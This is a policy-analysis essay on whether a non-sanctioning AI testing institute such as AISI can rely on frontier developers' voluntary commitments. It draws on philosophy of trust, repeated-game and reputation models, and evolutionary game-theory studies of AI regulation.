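On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet that commitment, whatever their motive. In her example, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a colleague misjudges quantities and regularly brings too much lunch to work, and Hawley eats the leftovers. She relies on him for lunch but doesn't trust him to provide it, because he has never undertaken to feed her. If he eats everything one day, she goes hungry but has no grounds for complaint.

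In Hawley's next version of the story, the two enjoy eating together, he describes what he plans to bring tomorrow, and she says how much she is looking forward to it. If this amounts to a commitment, which it can even if he never says "I promise", she can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology when he turns up with nothing.

If Anthropic had only been in the habit of lending AISI its models, AISI lost something useful when it did not get to test Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, but it had no grounds for feeling betrayed. If Anthropic had committed to lending each new model, or had discussed future tests in a way that encouraged AISI to plan around them, it owed AISI at least an explanation. An agreement to cooperate on testing "in general" could leave the two sides sincerely disagreeing about which of these cases applied, so AISI has good reason to get the scope of each commitment in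 writing, even if no court would enforce it.

The account also distinguishes distrust from merely not relying on someone. To distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and not to rely on them to meet it. If a developer has never said it would delay a release after a bad test, AISI should not plan on a delay. But AISI has no reason to distrust the developer on this point, because the developer made no commitment.

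A commitment gives AISI better grounds for complaint. If a developer withholds a model it had promised to share, AISI can say that the company broke its word, which is more damaging for ministers or newspapers to repeat than a complaint that AISI would have liked to see the model. This is a real gain for a body that can only speak out. But a commitment is not evidence that the developer will keep it. AISI would still need to know how seriously the company takes its commitments, and whether it has made others that conflict with them, such as a promise to Washington to wait for American approval.

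### Whether a company can have either

Ordinary goodwill belongs to particular people, and a company's managers and owners change, sometimes quickly. If the head of a safety team cares about AISI's work, that concern leaves with her when she resigns. According to Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Baier herself came to think that her account could not easily cover trust in organisations. Jones, however, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, allows that firms and government bodies have wills in a broad sense, and so can have goodwill.

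A commitment seems a sturdier basis for trust than goodwill, because a company can write it into a contract or a published policy that outlasts the people who signed it. But Hawley doubted that groups need any notion of trustworthiness beyond reliability. She thought we would lose little by giving up that notion, though she did not claim to prove that groups cannot be trustworthy.

One apparent loss is the right to resent an organisation that lets us down. Hawley thinks we can resent individuals instead, even when we cannot name them. People resent whoever wrote graffiti on their front door, but not the wind for blowing litter into the garden. She compares an organisation's statement to a reading from a complex machine. Nobody need vouch personally for the reading, but the people who designed and maintain the machine are responsible for making it accurate. On this view, a British official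 who felt betrayed over Mythos 5.1 should resent whoever took the decision, if that person had made any commitment to AISI, and treat Anthropic itself as a more or less reliable mechanism.

Hawley also thinks reliability is enough for institutions because we can simply require it of them, or "at least" of public ones. We cannot always require other people to be reliable in ways that matter to us, so she says we need the language of trustworthiness to pick out the particular respects in which they owe us reliability. But a frontier developer is a private company, and AISI has no power to require anything of it. AISI therefore deals with a developer much as one private person deals with another, and on Hawley's own reasoning it then helps to know what the other party has undertaken to do. Her argument works better for a regulator with legal powers.

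*Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) replies to Hawley more directly. Bennett agrees that resentment towards a corporation is philosophically doubtful. Many people were angry with BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which killed 11 workers, but some philosophers hold that such anger is meant for a wrongdoer who can feel the pain he has caused, and a corporation feels nothing. A corporation's negligence is also rarely a personal slight. Bennett thinks we can still distinguish trust from reliance without appealing to resentment. A corrupt politician may rely on weak courts to stay out of prison, but it would be odd to say that he trusts them. For Bennett, trusting a group means relying on it because one thinks well of its commitments and its capacity to act on them.

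He also describes three ways to find out whether a local factory is polluting the water. A resident can take the company's word, read the evidence it has given to the environmental regulator, or have the waste water tested. Only the first depends entirely on what the company chose to say. AISI learns about a model in all three ways, and its own tests correspond to testing the water. But when a developer says that it would delay a release, AISI has to take the developer's word because it cannot test future conduct.

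Bennett's version suits companies best, because an outsider can partly examine a company's capacity to act on a commitment. AISI could ask who has the authority to stop a launch, whether the chief executive can overrule that person, and whether a new owner would inherit the policy or could quickly cancel it. The answers don't depend on anyone's feelings. Favourable answers would give AISI some reason to trust the company to delay a release, but only a modest one, since the people who can commit a company to a policy can usually reverse it.

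### Trusting people to make them trustworthy

Trusting someone can sometimes supply the missing reason. H. J. N. Horsburgh introduced the idea of "therapeutic trust" in 1960. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with parents who leave teenagers in charge of the house or the car. The parents believe the teenagers may well abuse their trust, but hope that being trusted will make them more responsible in time. Their trust is less a prediction that the teenagers will look after the car than a demand that they should.

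Philip Pettit's 1995 essay "The Cunning of Trust" gives a more general explanation of why trusting people can make them more reliable. Most people want others to think well of them. Visibly relying on someone shows a good opinion of him, which he stands to lose if he fails, so he has a new reason to prove reliable. He doesn't have to be virtuous, because a fairly vain person would respond to this too.

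A company's employees, unlike the company itself, care what other people think of them. A safety researcher who has told AISI's scientists that a set of results is complete will not want them to discover that it isn't. The effect is probably weaker for employees who don't deal with the scientists directly. The executive who decides on a launch date may never have met them, and may care far more about what investors think.

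Therapeutic trust is also safer for the teenager's parents than for a developer's regulator. The parents will still be there next year to benefit from any improvement, and they can take back the keys. They can also insure the car and still trust the driver, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about a similar case. Nobody can insure AISI against the release of a dangerous model in the same way.

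Whether therapeutic trust makes sense depends on the stakes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AISI accepts a developer's own results on a minor test instead of repeating it. If there is a 40% chance that the results mislead, and misleading results would cost £100,000, the expected loss is £40,000. Suppose also that being trusted makes the developer 5 percentage points more likely to report honestly on each of ten later tests with the same stakes. That is worth £50,000, slightly more than the expected loss. If misleading results on the first test would instead cost £10 million, the expected loss rises to £4 million and the gain is still £50,000. AISI could therefore use therapeutic trust for small matters, but it would be reckless to begin with a decision about releasing a model that can attack computer networks.

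### A fine left unused

Experiments on punishment suggest that trust works best when the truster could have chosen otherwise. In an experiment published in 2003 by the economists Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, one player sent money to another, the experimenters multiplied it, and the sender asked for some of it back. Some senders could also threaten a fine if the recipient returned too little. Recipients returned the most when the sender could have threatened a fine but chose not to, less when no fine was available, and the least when the sender threatened one.

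The important comparison for AISI is between the two groups who faced no fine. Their material incentives were the same, but only a sender who had the option of threatening a fine could show something about her attitude by giving it up. AISI has no such option, so a developer that is not fined learns nothing about whether AISI trusts it. A regulator without sanctions therefore lacks one of the clearest ways of showing trust.

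John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found something similar outside the laboratory, in a study of Australian nursing homes. Homes whose managers felt that inspectors treated them as trustworthy tended to comply better at a later inspection. This may be partly because inspectors were more trusting towards managers who already intended to improve. But even if trust did cause the improvement, the inspectors could also impose sanctions, and the managers knew it. The study therefore supports holding penalties in reserve, an approach that regulatory scholars draw as an enforcement pyramid. It is much weaker evidence about a body like AISI, which has no penalties to impose.

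AISI could visibly give up a few things. It could let a developer fix a flaw before telling anyone else about it, or accept a document without asking for the underlying data. Each would show trust, but most would also leave AISI or the public knowing less. By contrast, a nursing home inspector who decides not to impose a fine still knows what she found.

Research on tax authorities is somewhat more encouraging for AISI. *Authorities' Coercive and Legitimate Power* (Hofmann, Hartl and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes coercive power, the ability to detect and punish, from legitimate power, the influence an authority gets from its lawful position, its expertise and the useful information it gives out. The paper reports four experiments, with 120, 130, 368 and 102 students. In the first, participants imagined paying tax at 40% in a fictitious country called Chomland. They faced a 15% chance of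 an audit and, if caught, had to repay the missing tax plus a fine of the same amount, so each unit of tax evaded brought an expected gain of 0.7 units. Some participants read that the authority was known for hard sanctions and others that it was lenient. Other experiments varied the authority's legitimate power, alone or together with its coercive power, and the last one replaced taxes with insurance claims.

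Punishing power made the relationship more hostile and made people feel more that they complied because they had to. Legitimate power increased voluntary cooperation and trust based on reasons, such as the authority's competence. Of the attitudes measured, only this reasoned trust helped explain why power affected people's intention to cooperate. AISI has expertise and a recognised public role, so the result suggests that it can win some willing cooperation without a power to fine.

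But Hofmann and colleagues also cite an experiment in which high legitimate power produced voluntary cooperation only where someone could punish the rule-breakers. Surveys of taxpayers suggest something similar. Gangl, Hofmann and Kirchler (2015), in *Tax authorities' interaction with taxpayers*, cite two studies in which compliance was highest where people saw the authority as both powerful and trustworthy. They also argue, however, that harsh controls damage the automatic trust that people place in an authority out of habit or a shared identity, partly because people take controls as a sign that the authority does not trust them. If developers resemble taxpayers, AISI's expertise would probably do more good if it were backed by a sanction. The resemblance is loose, since the Chomland studies measured what students intended to do, and a developer's lawyers and accountants would certainly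 have worked out that evasion was profitable.

### Why dependent parties trust too much

Experiments by Oliver Schilke, Martin Reimann and Karen Cook suggest that dependent people trust more because they want to. If so, hope can easily distort a regulator's view of a company's goodwill, which it has to judge from tone, helpfulness and apparent sincerity. Hope is less likely to distort its view of whether the company made a particular commitment and whether it kept the last one. A dependent regulator would therefore do better to base its judgement on commitments, even if it privately thinks well of the people it deals with.

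A shared background could make the problem worse. Gangl and colleagues expect automatic trust to arise where people see each other as members of the same group. If a testing institute recruits from the companies it tests, its staff may trust those companies automatically, and that trust may feel to them like expert judgement.

In her Tanner Lectures on trust (1991), Baier warned that exploitation can go unnoticed for long periods "because it is bland and friendly". She also thought that healthy trust seldom needs to be stated, and treated the words "Trust me!" as a danger signal. The AISI director's remark about "trusted relationships" is only a faint signal of this kind, because he was describing AISI's work to a parliamentary committee and not reassuring a partner. Still, the committee could fairly have asked him what the trust was based on.

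None of this shows that AISI trusts developers too much. Unlike a player in a laboratory game, an agency can assign one person to obtain the next model and another to judge whether the company kept its word about the last one. It can also keep records, which last longer than anyone's friendly impressions. But if ministers measure an institute's success by how many models it gets to test, its managers have a professional reason to think well of the companies that supply them, which the students in the experiments did not. The experiments cannot show which of these effects is stronger, but they do give a good reason to have someone outside the testing team assess each developer's record.

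### Trust that both sides can see

Baier ended her 1986 paper with a test of whether a trust relationship is morally decent. The relationship must be able to survive each side learning what the other relies on to keep it going. If a husband counts on his wife's fear of him, she will tend to look for ways out of his power once she finds out. If she counts on his gullibility, he will become less gullible when he learns this. But if each relies on the other's love, concern for a common good or professional pride, finding this out is more likely to strengthen what they rely on.

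Some of what AISI relies on would pass easily. Developers want expert testing and the credit it brings. They already know that AISI counts on this, and knowing it gives them no reason to want either less. The same is true of their safety staff's pride. Unreciprocated generosity is less secure. Baier thought that knowing others are counting on such generosity can destroy trust, and a company might well tire of lending its models if it felt that AISI took the loans for granted.

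Baier made an exception for cases such as policing, where some fear is proper and its absence would unsettle people's trust. A regulator with legal powers would rely partly on developers' fear of penalties, and on her view that need not be corrupt. A promise can pass the test and still be unsafe to rely on. A developer and AISI could be completely open about their motives, and the developer could still release a dangerous model because the revenue mattered more to it. The test also covers only two parties at a time, which Baier regarded as a defect, so it cannot account for a request from the White House.

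The test is most useful for examining what a developer might rely on in AISI. Suppose a company lends its models freely because it expects that AISI, afraid of losing access, will go easy on it in public. The arrangement could run smoothly for years as long as nobody mentioned that expectation. If AISI's scientists learned of it, those with professional pride would want to publish their next bad result in full, and the company would then have less reason to lend them another model. AISI could find out whether it has such a relationship by telling developers in advance that it will publish serious findings whether or not they like them, and seeing which of them still lend their models.

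## Repeated dealings when one side cannot retaliate

A developer with no goodwill or sense of duty may still keep a promise to a regulator if it expects to deal with that regulator again. Economists study this with repeated games, models in which the same parties interact many times and can respond to past conduct. People who would cheat a stranger often deal honestly with a regular partner, because the partner can punish them later for cheating. AISI expects to deal with the same few companies for years, but it has almost no way to punish them. A small model helps locate the step where the usual argument fails.

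### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose a developer has promised to delay the release of any model that does badly in AISI's tests. Breaking the promise gives the developer a one-time gain g, such as the revenue from an earlier launch. With probability q, somebody finds out, and the developer then loses L in every later period. A period might be the time between two major model releases.

Later losses matter less to the developer than immediate ones. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the developer values the next period relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9, losing £1 million next period is as bad as losing £900,000 today, and losing it two periods from now is as bad as losing £810,000 today. A developer has a low δ if it is impatient or if it thinks the relationship may soon end.

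The losses after discovery are therefore worth L × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) today. Multiplying the series in brackets by δ removes its first term and leaves the rest. The series minus δ times itself is thus δ, which makes the whole series equal to δ/(1−δ). The developer suffers the losses only with probability q, so it keeps its promise if

g ≤ q · L · δ/(1−δ)

Suppose g is £10 million and q is 0.5. For a patient developer with δ at 0.9, the last fraction is 9 and the condition becomes 10 ≤ 4.5L, so L must be at least £2.2 million per period. For an impatient developer with δ at 0.6, the fraction is 1.5 and L must be at least £13.3 million. A single fine paid one period later could replace the continuing loss, but it would have to be about £22 million for the patient developer and £33 million for the impatient one.

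The condition doesn't change if the developer faces the same temptation in every period, as long as discovery ends its chances to gain. A developer that wouldn't gain by breaking the promise once wouldn't gain by breaking it repeatedly.

The gain, g, also includes any trouble with another government that a developer avoids by breaking its word. Suppose a developer expected that sharing a model with AISI would cost it £50 million in its dealings with Washington. Even if it gained nothing else by withholding the model, and δ were 0.9, L would have to be at least £11.1 million per period for the developer to keep its promise of access.

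If a developer breaks its promise of access, it loses the value of the test, so its gain from breaking the promise, g, is smaller by that amount. No comparable loss reduces its gain from releasing a model after a bad test.

### Who imposes the loss

The loss L is S + E + O, where S is any loss the regulator imposes by sanction, E is any loss it imposes by exit, and O is any loss others impose, such as customers or other governments.

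For AISI, S is zero. E is close to zero, because the developer knows that AISI can hardly afford to leave. In an earlier illustration, an institute in this position imposed an expected cost of about £200,000 a year. Rearranging the condition gives the patience that a developer would need:

δ ≥ g/(g + qL)

With g at £10 million, q at 0.5 and L at £200,000, the annual discount factor δ must be at least 0.99. Few companies in a fast-moving industry are that patient, or that sure their present relationships will last. If E is also zero and nobody else acts, the right-hand side equals 1, so no discount factor below 1 is enough and the developer breaks its promise whenever it would gain by doing so.

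Better detection cannot make up for this. Raising q from 0.5 to 1 halves the loss needed to keep the developer honest, but a developer that is certain to be caught still loses nothing if nobody acts on it. AISI presumably knew at once that it did not have Mythos 5.1, so q is already close to 1 for the promise of access, and better checks would add little.

The folk theorem, a well-known result in game theory, may seem to offer more hope. It holds, roughly, that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour, including full cooperation, as long as each gets more than its "minmax" payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can.

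Suppose a developer earns £100 million per period if it keeps its promise and £110 million if it breaks it. A regulator that could fine the developer £20 million per period could hold its earnings to £100 million or less, whatever the developer did. If the developer broke the promise and was fined, it would earn £90 million, less than by keeping the promise, so a patient developer would cooperate. A regulator that cannot impose any penalty cannot push the developer below £110 million, so that is the developer's minmax payoff. Keeping the promise would give it less, and the theorem excludes any such outcome. Meeting repeatedly does not change this, because the developer can take £110 million every time.

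### The developer can retaliate

The same condition, with the roles reversed, shows how strongly the threat of losing access pushes AISI towards leniency. Let g be the value to AISI of publishing a damaging report in full instead of softening it, q the chance that the developer responds by withholding its later models, and L the loss to AISI in each period without them. If g is 10, q is 0.5, L is 4 and δ is 0.9, the expected loss is 18, which is more than g, so an institute that weighed only these quantities would soften the report.

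The problem gets worse as the institute becomes more patient. If it were less patient, with δ at 0.6, the expected loss would fall to 3 and it would publish. A director who planned to leave within the year might therefore be franker than one who wanted a lasting relationship with the companies. The developer can also easily detect a harsh report by reading it.

Scientists who value their reputations have a larger g, and an institute with several suppliers loses less when one leaves. But L could be very large if the companies acted together or if one company's model were far ahead of the rest.

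### Scholz's game and the enforcement pyramid

These arguments come from literature on regulation in which the regulator can usually retaliate. In 1984, the political scientist John Scholz modelled enforcement as a game between a firm and an agency. The firm chooses whether to comply in good faith or evade the rules, and the agency chooses whether to enforce them flexibly, overlooking small and honest mistakes, or strictly, by the letter of the law. The grid gives illustrative payoffs for each side, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

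| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm 3, agency 3 | Firm 1, agency 4 |
| Firm evades | Firm 4, agency 1 | Firm 2, agency 2 |

If the agency and the firm meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The firm does better by evading whatever the agency does, and the agency does better by being strict whatever the firm does, so they end up with 2 each, although both would prefer 3. Scholz argued that an agency that meets the firm repeatedly can escape this dilemma through "tit for tat", a strategy the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous. The agency starts out flexible, becomes strict after the firm evades, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies.

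With the payoffs above, the firm gains 1 by evading (4 instead of 3) and then loses 1 in each later period of conflict (2 instead of 3). If the agency always notices evasion, the firm complies when δ is at least 0.5, which doesn't require much patience. Without the option of strict enforcement, the firm chooses between 3 and 4 in every period and always evades. AISI is in this situation because it can be flexible but has no rules to enforce strictly.

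The economist and lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite built on Scholz's game in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew enforcement as a pyramid. Most regulation happens at the base, where inspectors persuade and advise. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the firm's licence. Ayres and Braithwaite recommended starting at the bottom because persuasion is cheap and preserves the goodwill of firms that want to comply. They thought persuasion works best when everyone knows the regulator can escalate to severe penalties, and called such a regulator a "benign big gun".

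A regulator may depend on its highest penalties even if it hardly ever uses them. Suppose a developer that ignores AISI's advice faces a 50% chance of eventually paying a £10 million fine and a 10% chance of a suspension that would cost it £200 million. The expected cost is £25 million, of which £20 million comes from the suspension. If the developer would gain £10 million by ignoring the advice, the two penalties together deter it, but the fine alone does not, because its expected cost is only £5 million.

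AISI can persuade developers but not punish them. Persuasion is useful because some breaches come from ignorance or carelessness, and a developer that wants to release a safe model will be glad to hear about a flaw. But a developer that has heard the advice and calculated that it will benefit from ignoring it can do so. AISI can then only try to persuade a body with stronger powers, such as the EU's AI Office, to take up the case, or persuade ministers to legislate.

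Ayres and Braithwaite also warned against giving regulators drastic penalties without moderate ones. A regulator whose only penalty is drastic can hardly use it for ordinary offences, and firms know this. The American export controls of June 2026 had this defect, and a graduated series of moderate fines would have been easier to use.

### The last rounds of a race

Even a large L may fail to keep a developer honest near the end of a relationship, which is known as an endgame effect. Suppose L is £4 million, nearly twice what a patient developer needs to stay honest when g is £10 million. If the relationship has a known last period, only the losses before then count. The developer keeps its promise with eight periods left, when the expected loss is about £10.3 million, but breaks it with seven left, when the expected loss is about £9.4 million.

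If L consists only of a partner's future cooperation, cooperation can break down in every period. Neither side expects the other to cooperate in the last period, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period.

No such date exists in AI, but some people expect the competition to have a winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that AI systems will eventually be powerful enough to give whoever controls them a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. A developer that believed it was close to such a lead would expect an enormous gain, g, from a breach, and would expect to care much less about anyone's displeasure afterwards. Suppose it sees a 50% chance in each period that its present relationships will stop mattering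 to it. Its δ then falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the L needed to prevent a breach worth £10 million rises from £2.2 million to £24.4 million. If the gain is £1 billion, L must be about £2.4 billion per period.

The developer only needs to believe that it can gain the lead. A regulator could also have trouble predicting the change, since the company kept its past promises when g was ordinary.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is in no one's interest, not even the likely winner's, because it greatly increases risks that the winner would share. A developer that accepted this argument would see a much smaller g, perhaps even a negative one. But the argument helps only if the tempted developer accepts it, and companies close to winning are probably the hardest to convince.

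Law can help even when companies would like to cooperate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a game between a company that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it. In some cases, a legal minimum for safety makes the technology safer and leaves both companies better off. They don't reach this outcome by themselves, because nothing prevents the specialist from switching to a more profitable strategy "in the final hour". The rule serves as a commitment device, which penalizes or prevents breaking a promise later. In other cases, a weak minimum for the specialist led the general developer to spend less on safety, and the product ended up less safe than with no rule.

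Rivals might also restrain each other without any regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers Anthropic's September 2026 call to "pace the frontier" by slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. In the paper's model, two firms choose at each moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed, slower rate. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

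If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. At intermediate risk, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both possible equilibria, and at high risk only mutual restraint is. These results apply to strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the safety threshold. Suppose the firms are level, racing together would raise their profits by 10% a year, and the threshold rises at half their top speed. The formulas then imply that both firms would prefer pacing together to racing forever if the disaster risk from racing were equivalent to more than 5% a year. Yet each may still race if it expects the other to, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

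In the model, no institution punishes the firms. They are deterred by the prospect of a disaster and of a rival speeding up again. Both would be part of O in the keeping condition. They only partly protect the public, because the firms count the profits they would lose in a disaster but not the harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if the firms took social losses into account.

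They also find that secrecy undermines restraint. If a firm can hide its latest capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. An institute that sees models before release could in principle shorten this delay, but only if the developers let it tell their rivals what it saw.

### Models that assume a punisher

Researchers have used evolutionary game theory to build more elaborate models of AI regulation. Players in these models copy others who are doing better, without having to calculate their best strategy, and the researchers examine which behaviour spreads. Most of the models include someone who can punish an unsafe developer.

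*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the problem of voluntary promises. In its model, two developers race through many rounds towards a large prize. Safe development costs money and is slower, but a developer that works unsafely may lose its gains in a disaster. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, developers choose safety on their own when the probability of disaster is above about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off as a group if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Below 33%, the group gains more from taking the risk.

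*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) had already added sanctions and rewards to this race. Han and colleagues object to punishing all unsafe development because this also suppresses risk-taking when the risk is below 33%, where it benefits the group, a problem they call over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the middle range of risk, but early in a technology's life nobody knows the risk well enough to do so.

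One proposed solution is to let developers choose whether to promise each other safety. If a developer promises and then acts unsafely, its development is slowed, either by the other developer, at some loss to itself, or by an outside institution. Developers that never promised are not punished. In simulations, developers that take risks without promising safety prevail where the risk is low, and those that promise, keep their word and punish cheats prevail in much of the middle range. This works better than punishing all unsafe behavior because developers can see who has refused to promise and stop playing safe against them.

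This is a good argument for using voluntary commitments to sort developers, but it gives little support to the kind AISI relies on, because the model penalizes developers that choose to make a promise and then break it. Even in the model, some developers that make false promises survive when punishing them slows the punisher as much as it slows them. With no punishment at all, a developer could exploit everyone who believed its false promise.

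The case against over-regulation also depends on whose losses count, and the model includes only developers' payoffs. With a 20% risk of disaster, and leaving out the small profits earned along the way, a pair of unsafe developers gets 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times the expected return of a safe pair, so a rule against unsafe work counts as a loss to society in the model. But if each disaster also harmed the public by twice the safe pair's return, the total would fall to 1.2 − (0.2 × 2) = 0.8, and the rule would be justified. The argument against blanket rules is therefore strongest for products whose failures hurt mainly their makers.

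Han and colleagues point out that a vaccine developer has to satisfy the authorities before it can sell its vaccine, while the winner of an AI race can usually deploy its product without approval. Pre-market approval is a strong sanction because the regulator can block a product without having to withdraw one already on the market.

In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) model users, developers and regulators. Users adopt an AI system or refuse it, developers make it safe or unsafe, and regulators enforce the rules or avoid the cost of doing so. A developer does better by making its system safe if the punishment, multiplied by the share of users who adopt and the share of regulators who enforce, exceeds the cost of safety. In the main example, the punishment is 1.5 and safety costs 0.5, so the product of the two shares must exceed one third, as it does when 60% of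 users adopt and 60% of regulators enforce. If the punishment is zero, a developer never does better by making its system safe, however many regulators enforce the rules.

Even this punisher is unreliable, because in the basic version of the model regulators always do better by not enforcing, since enforcement costs them money and earns them nothing. Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. One is for governments to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, but this sometimes produces a cycle in which developers comply, regulators relax because there is nobody left to catch, and unsafe development returns. The other is for users to refuse to adopt AI systems when the regulator has a bad reputation, which works when regulation costs 0.5 but not when it costs 5. They therefore advise governments to invest in their capacity to assess large models, as Britain did with AISI. In their own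 model, though, such investment makes enforcement cheaper but doesn't increase the punishment, and AISI cannot impose any.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the same game, with the punishment still at 1.5. They expected that ten rounds instead of one might improve cooperation, as repetition does in many other games. With GPT-4o in all the roles, developers and regulators cooperated at first but did so less over the ten rounds. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell at first and then recovered. Such a sharp difference between two models, both now old, is better evidence of how they were trained than of how a company would treat a regulator.

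### Models in which users punish

Users can sometimes punish developers in the regulator's place. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models a game in which journalists and other commentators can investigate developers. It still includes a regulator that punishes, but the game's payoffs make the regulator unnecessary when commentators investigate properly and users follow their advice. Nobody then adopts an unsafe product, so its developer earns nothing whether or not the regulator does its job.

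*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models AI development without a regulator. Users can pay for a careful news source that usually identifies unsafe developers correctly, or follow a free one that is right only half the time. If every user follows the careful source, a developer earns 4 from each adoption, and safety costs 0.5, the model's payoffs imply that developers do better by being safe when the source is right at least 56% of the time. That threshold rises to 88% if safety costs 3. In the simulations, cooperation collapsed when reports were too inaccurate, when users had to pay too much for them, or when safety was too expensive.

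Safety may sometimes be very expensive for frontier AI developers, since it can mean holding back a finished model. Users refuse a product because it might hurt them, but they have less reason to refuse a model that works well for them just because a stranger could use it to attack a hospital.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated dealings between users and developers, and treats trust as checking less often. It models the regulator only as a fixed punishment for unsafe products. An outcome in which developers make safe products and everyone adopts them without checking is stable only if this punishment exceeds the extra cost of safety. But in one simulation with a punishment of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5, developers still became fully safe when the cost of checking was low.

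Over ten rounds, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 per round from users who always adopt, but only 0.39 on average from users who check and leave after the first bad round. The punishment alone does not deter unsafe development, and almost all the deterrence comes from users leaving. When the cost of checking rose, more users adopted without checking and developers began to exploit them. At a cost of 0.5, the population cycled between safe and unsafe development, and at a cost of 1, it ended with unsafe products that nobody used. When Bashir and colleagues instead let the players learn by trial and error, safe development survived somewhat higher checking costs because some users kept checking.

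AISI cannot leave a developer as these users can, but it can make checking easier for them by publishing what it finds. In this model, a test report that thousands of customers read and act on could hurt a developer far more than anything AISI could do by itself. A developer that foresaw this would have another reason to withhold its next AI model from AISI.

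## Reputation with customers, investors, staff and other governments

A developer that breaks a promise to AISI may lose customers, investors or staff, even though AISI cannot impose any loss itself. In the condition for keeping a promise, these losses are O, and for AISI they make up almost all of L. They depend on the developer's reputation, which here means that others use its past conduct to decide how to deal with it. For example, a bank might stop buying from a developer because of how the developer had treated AISI.

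Economists have two main explanations for why anyone gives up a gain to protect a reputation. In one, people judge a party's character by its past conduct. In the other, a community punishes anyone who cheats one of its members, whatever it thinks of the cheat's character.

### Learning what kind of company it is

David Kreps and Robert Wilson developed the explanation based on character in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). In their model, a chain store faces one possible competitor after another and can start a price war against any that enters its market. Price wars lose money, so a store that cared only about profit would not fight the last competitor. But if competitors see even a small chance that the store likes fighting, a profit-minded store has a reason to fight early competitors to keep later ones away.

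The same reasoning applies to promises. Suppose a developer sells to two customers in turn and promises each a safe product. A customer who buys gains 1 if the developer keeps its promise and loses 1 if it breaks it. A customer who doesn't buy gets 0. Each customer therefore buys only if he thinks the developer is at least 50% likely to keep its promise. The developer earns 2 from a sale if it keeps the promise and 3 if it breaks it. A committed developer always keeps its promises, while a calculating one keeps them only when doing so earns it more overall. The customers initially think there is a one-in-three chance that the developer is committed.

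If there were only one customer, a calculating developer would break its promise. Expecting this, the customer would put the chance of a kept promise at one in three and stay away. With two customers, the calculating developer has a future sale to protect. In equilibrium it keeps its first promise half the time, so the first customer expects a kept promise with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, and buys. If the developer breaks that promise, the second customer knows it is calculating and stays away. If it keeps the promise, he raises his estimate that it is committed to (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2, which leaves him indifferent between buying and staying away. With a discount factor of 0.9, he then buys 37% of the time, just enough to make keeping the first promise worthwhile for a calculating developer.

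The kept promise raised the second customer's estimate only from 33% to 50%, because half of all calculating developers would have kept it too. If many more customers were still to come, a calculating developer would keep every early promise, and customers could learn nothing about its character from its perfect record. AISI should be similarly cautious about a developer's good record from years when the company had a lot of future business to protect.

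The developer also gains from keeping its first promise only because the second customer can refuse to buy. If he had to buy, a calculating developer would break both promises and earn 3 each time.

### A judge who could not enforce his judgments

The explanation based on community punishment doesn't require anyone to learn about character. For example, *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast, 1990) models the private judges, known as law merchants, who settled disputes at medieval trade fairs. Merchants came from many cities and might never deal with the same partner twice. The judge in the model cannot seize goods or imprison anyone.

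Before a trade, each merchant can pay the judge a small fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. If one merchant cheats, the other can complain to the judge, but only if he paid for the enquiry. The cheat can refuse to pay the damages the judge awards, but the judge records the refusal. Other merchants won't deal honestly with someone who has an unpaid judgment, so he gains nothing from trading with them.

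Suppose an honest trade earns each merchant 10 silver coins, cheating an honest partner earns 15, and an enquiry costs 1. A complaint costs 2 and brings damages of 10. A merchant who cheats and then pays the damages keeps only 5, so he does better by trading honestly. If he refuses to pay, he saves 10 coins but loses 9 at every later fair. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses are worth 81 coins today, so he pays. His victim therefore gains by complaining, since the complaint costs 2 and recovers 10. Merchants also pay for the enquiry, because a merchant who skipped it could not complain and his partner would be free to cheat him. The system works as long as the discount factor is at least about 0.53.

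AISI resembles this judge in some ways. It cannot punish anyone, but it can find out what a developer did and tell people who might act on it. But buyers do not have to consult AISI before they use a model, and AISI cannot award them damages. The judge also depended on merchants having other people to trade with. If a cheat were the only salt seller, merchants would buy from him even if he hadn't paid a judgment, and he would have no reason to pay. A regulator that cannot stop dealing with a developer has to rely on customers, investors and employees who can.

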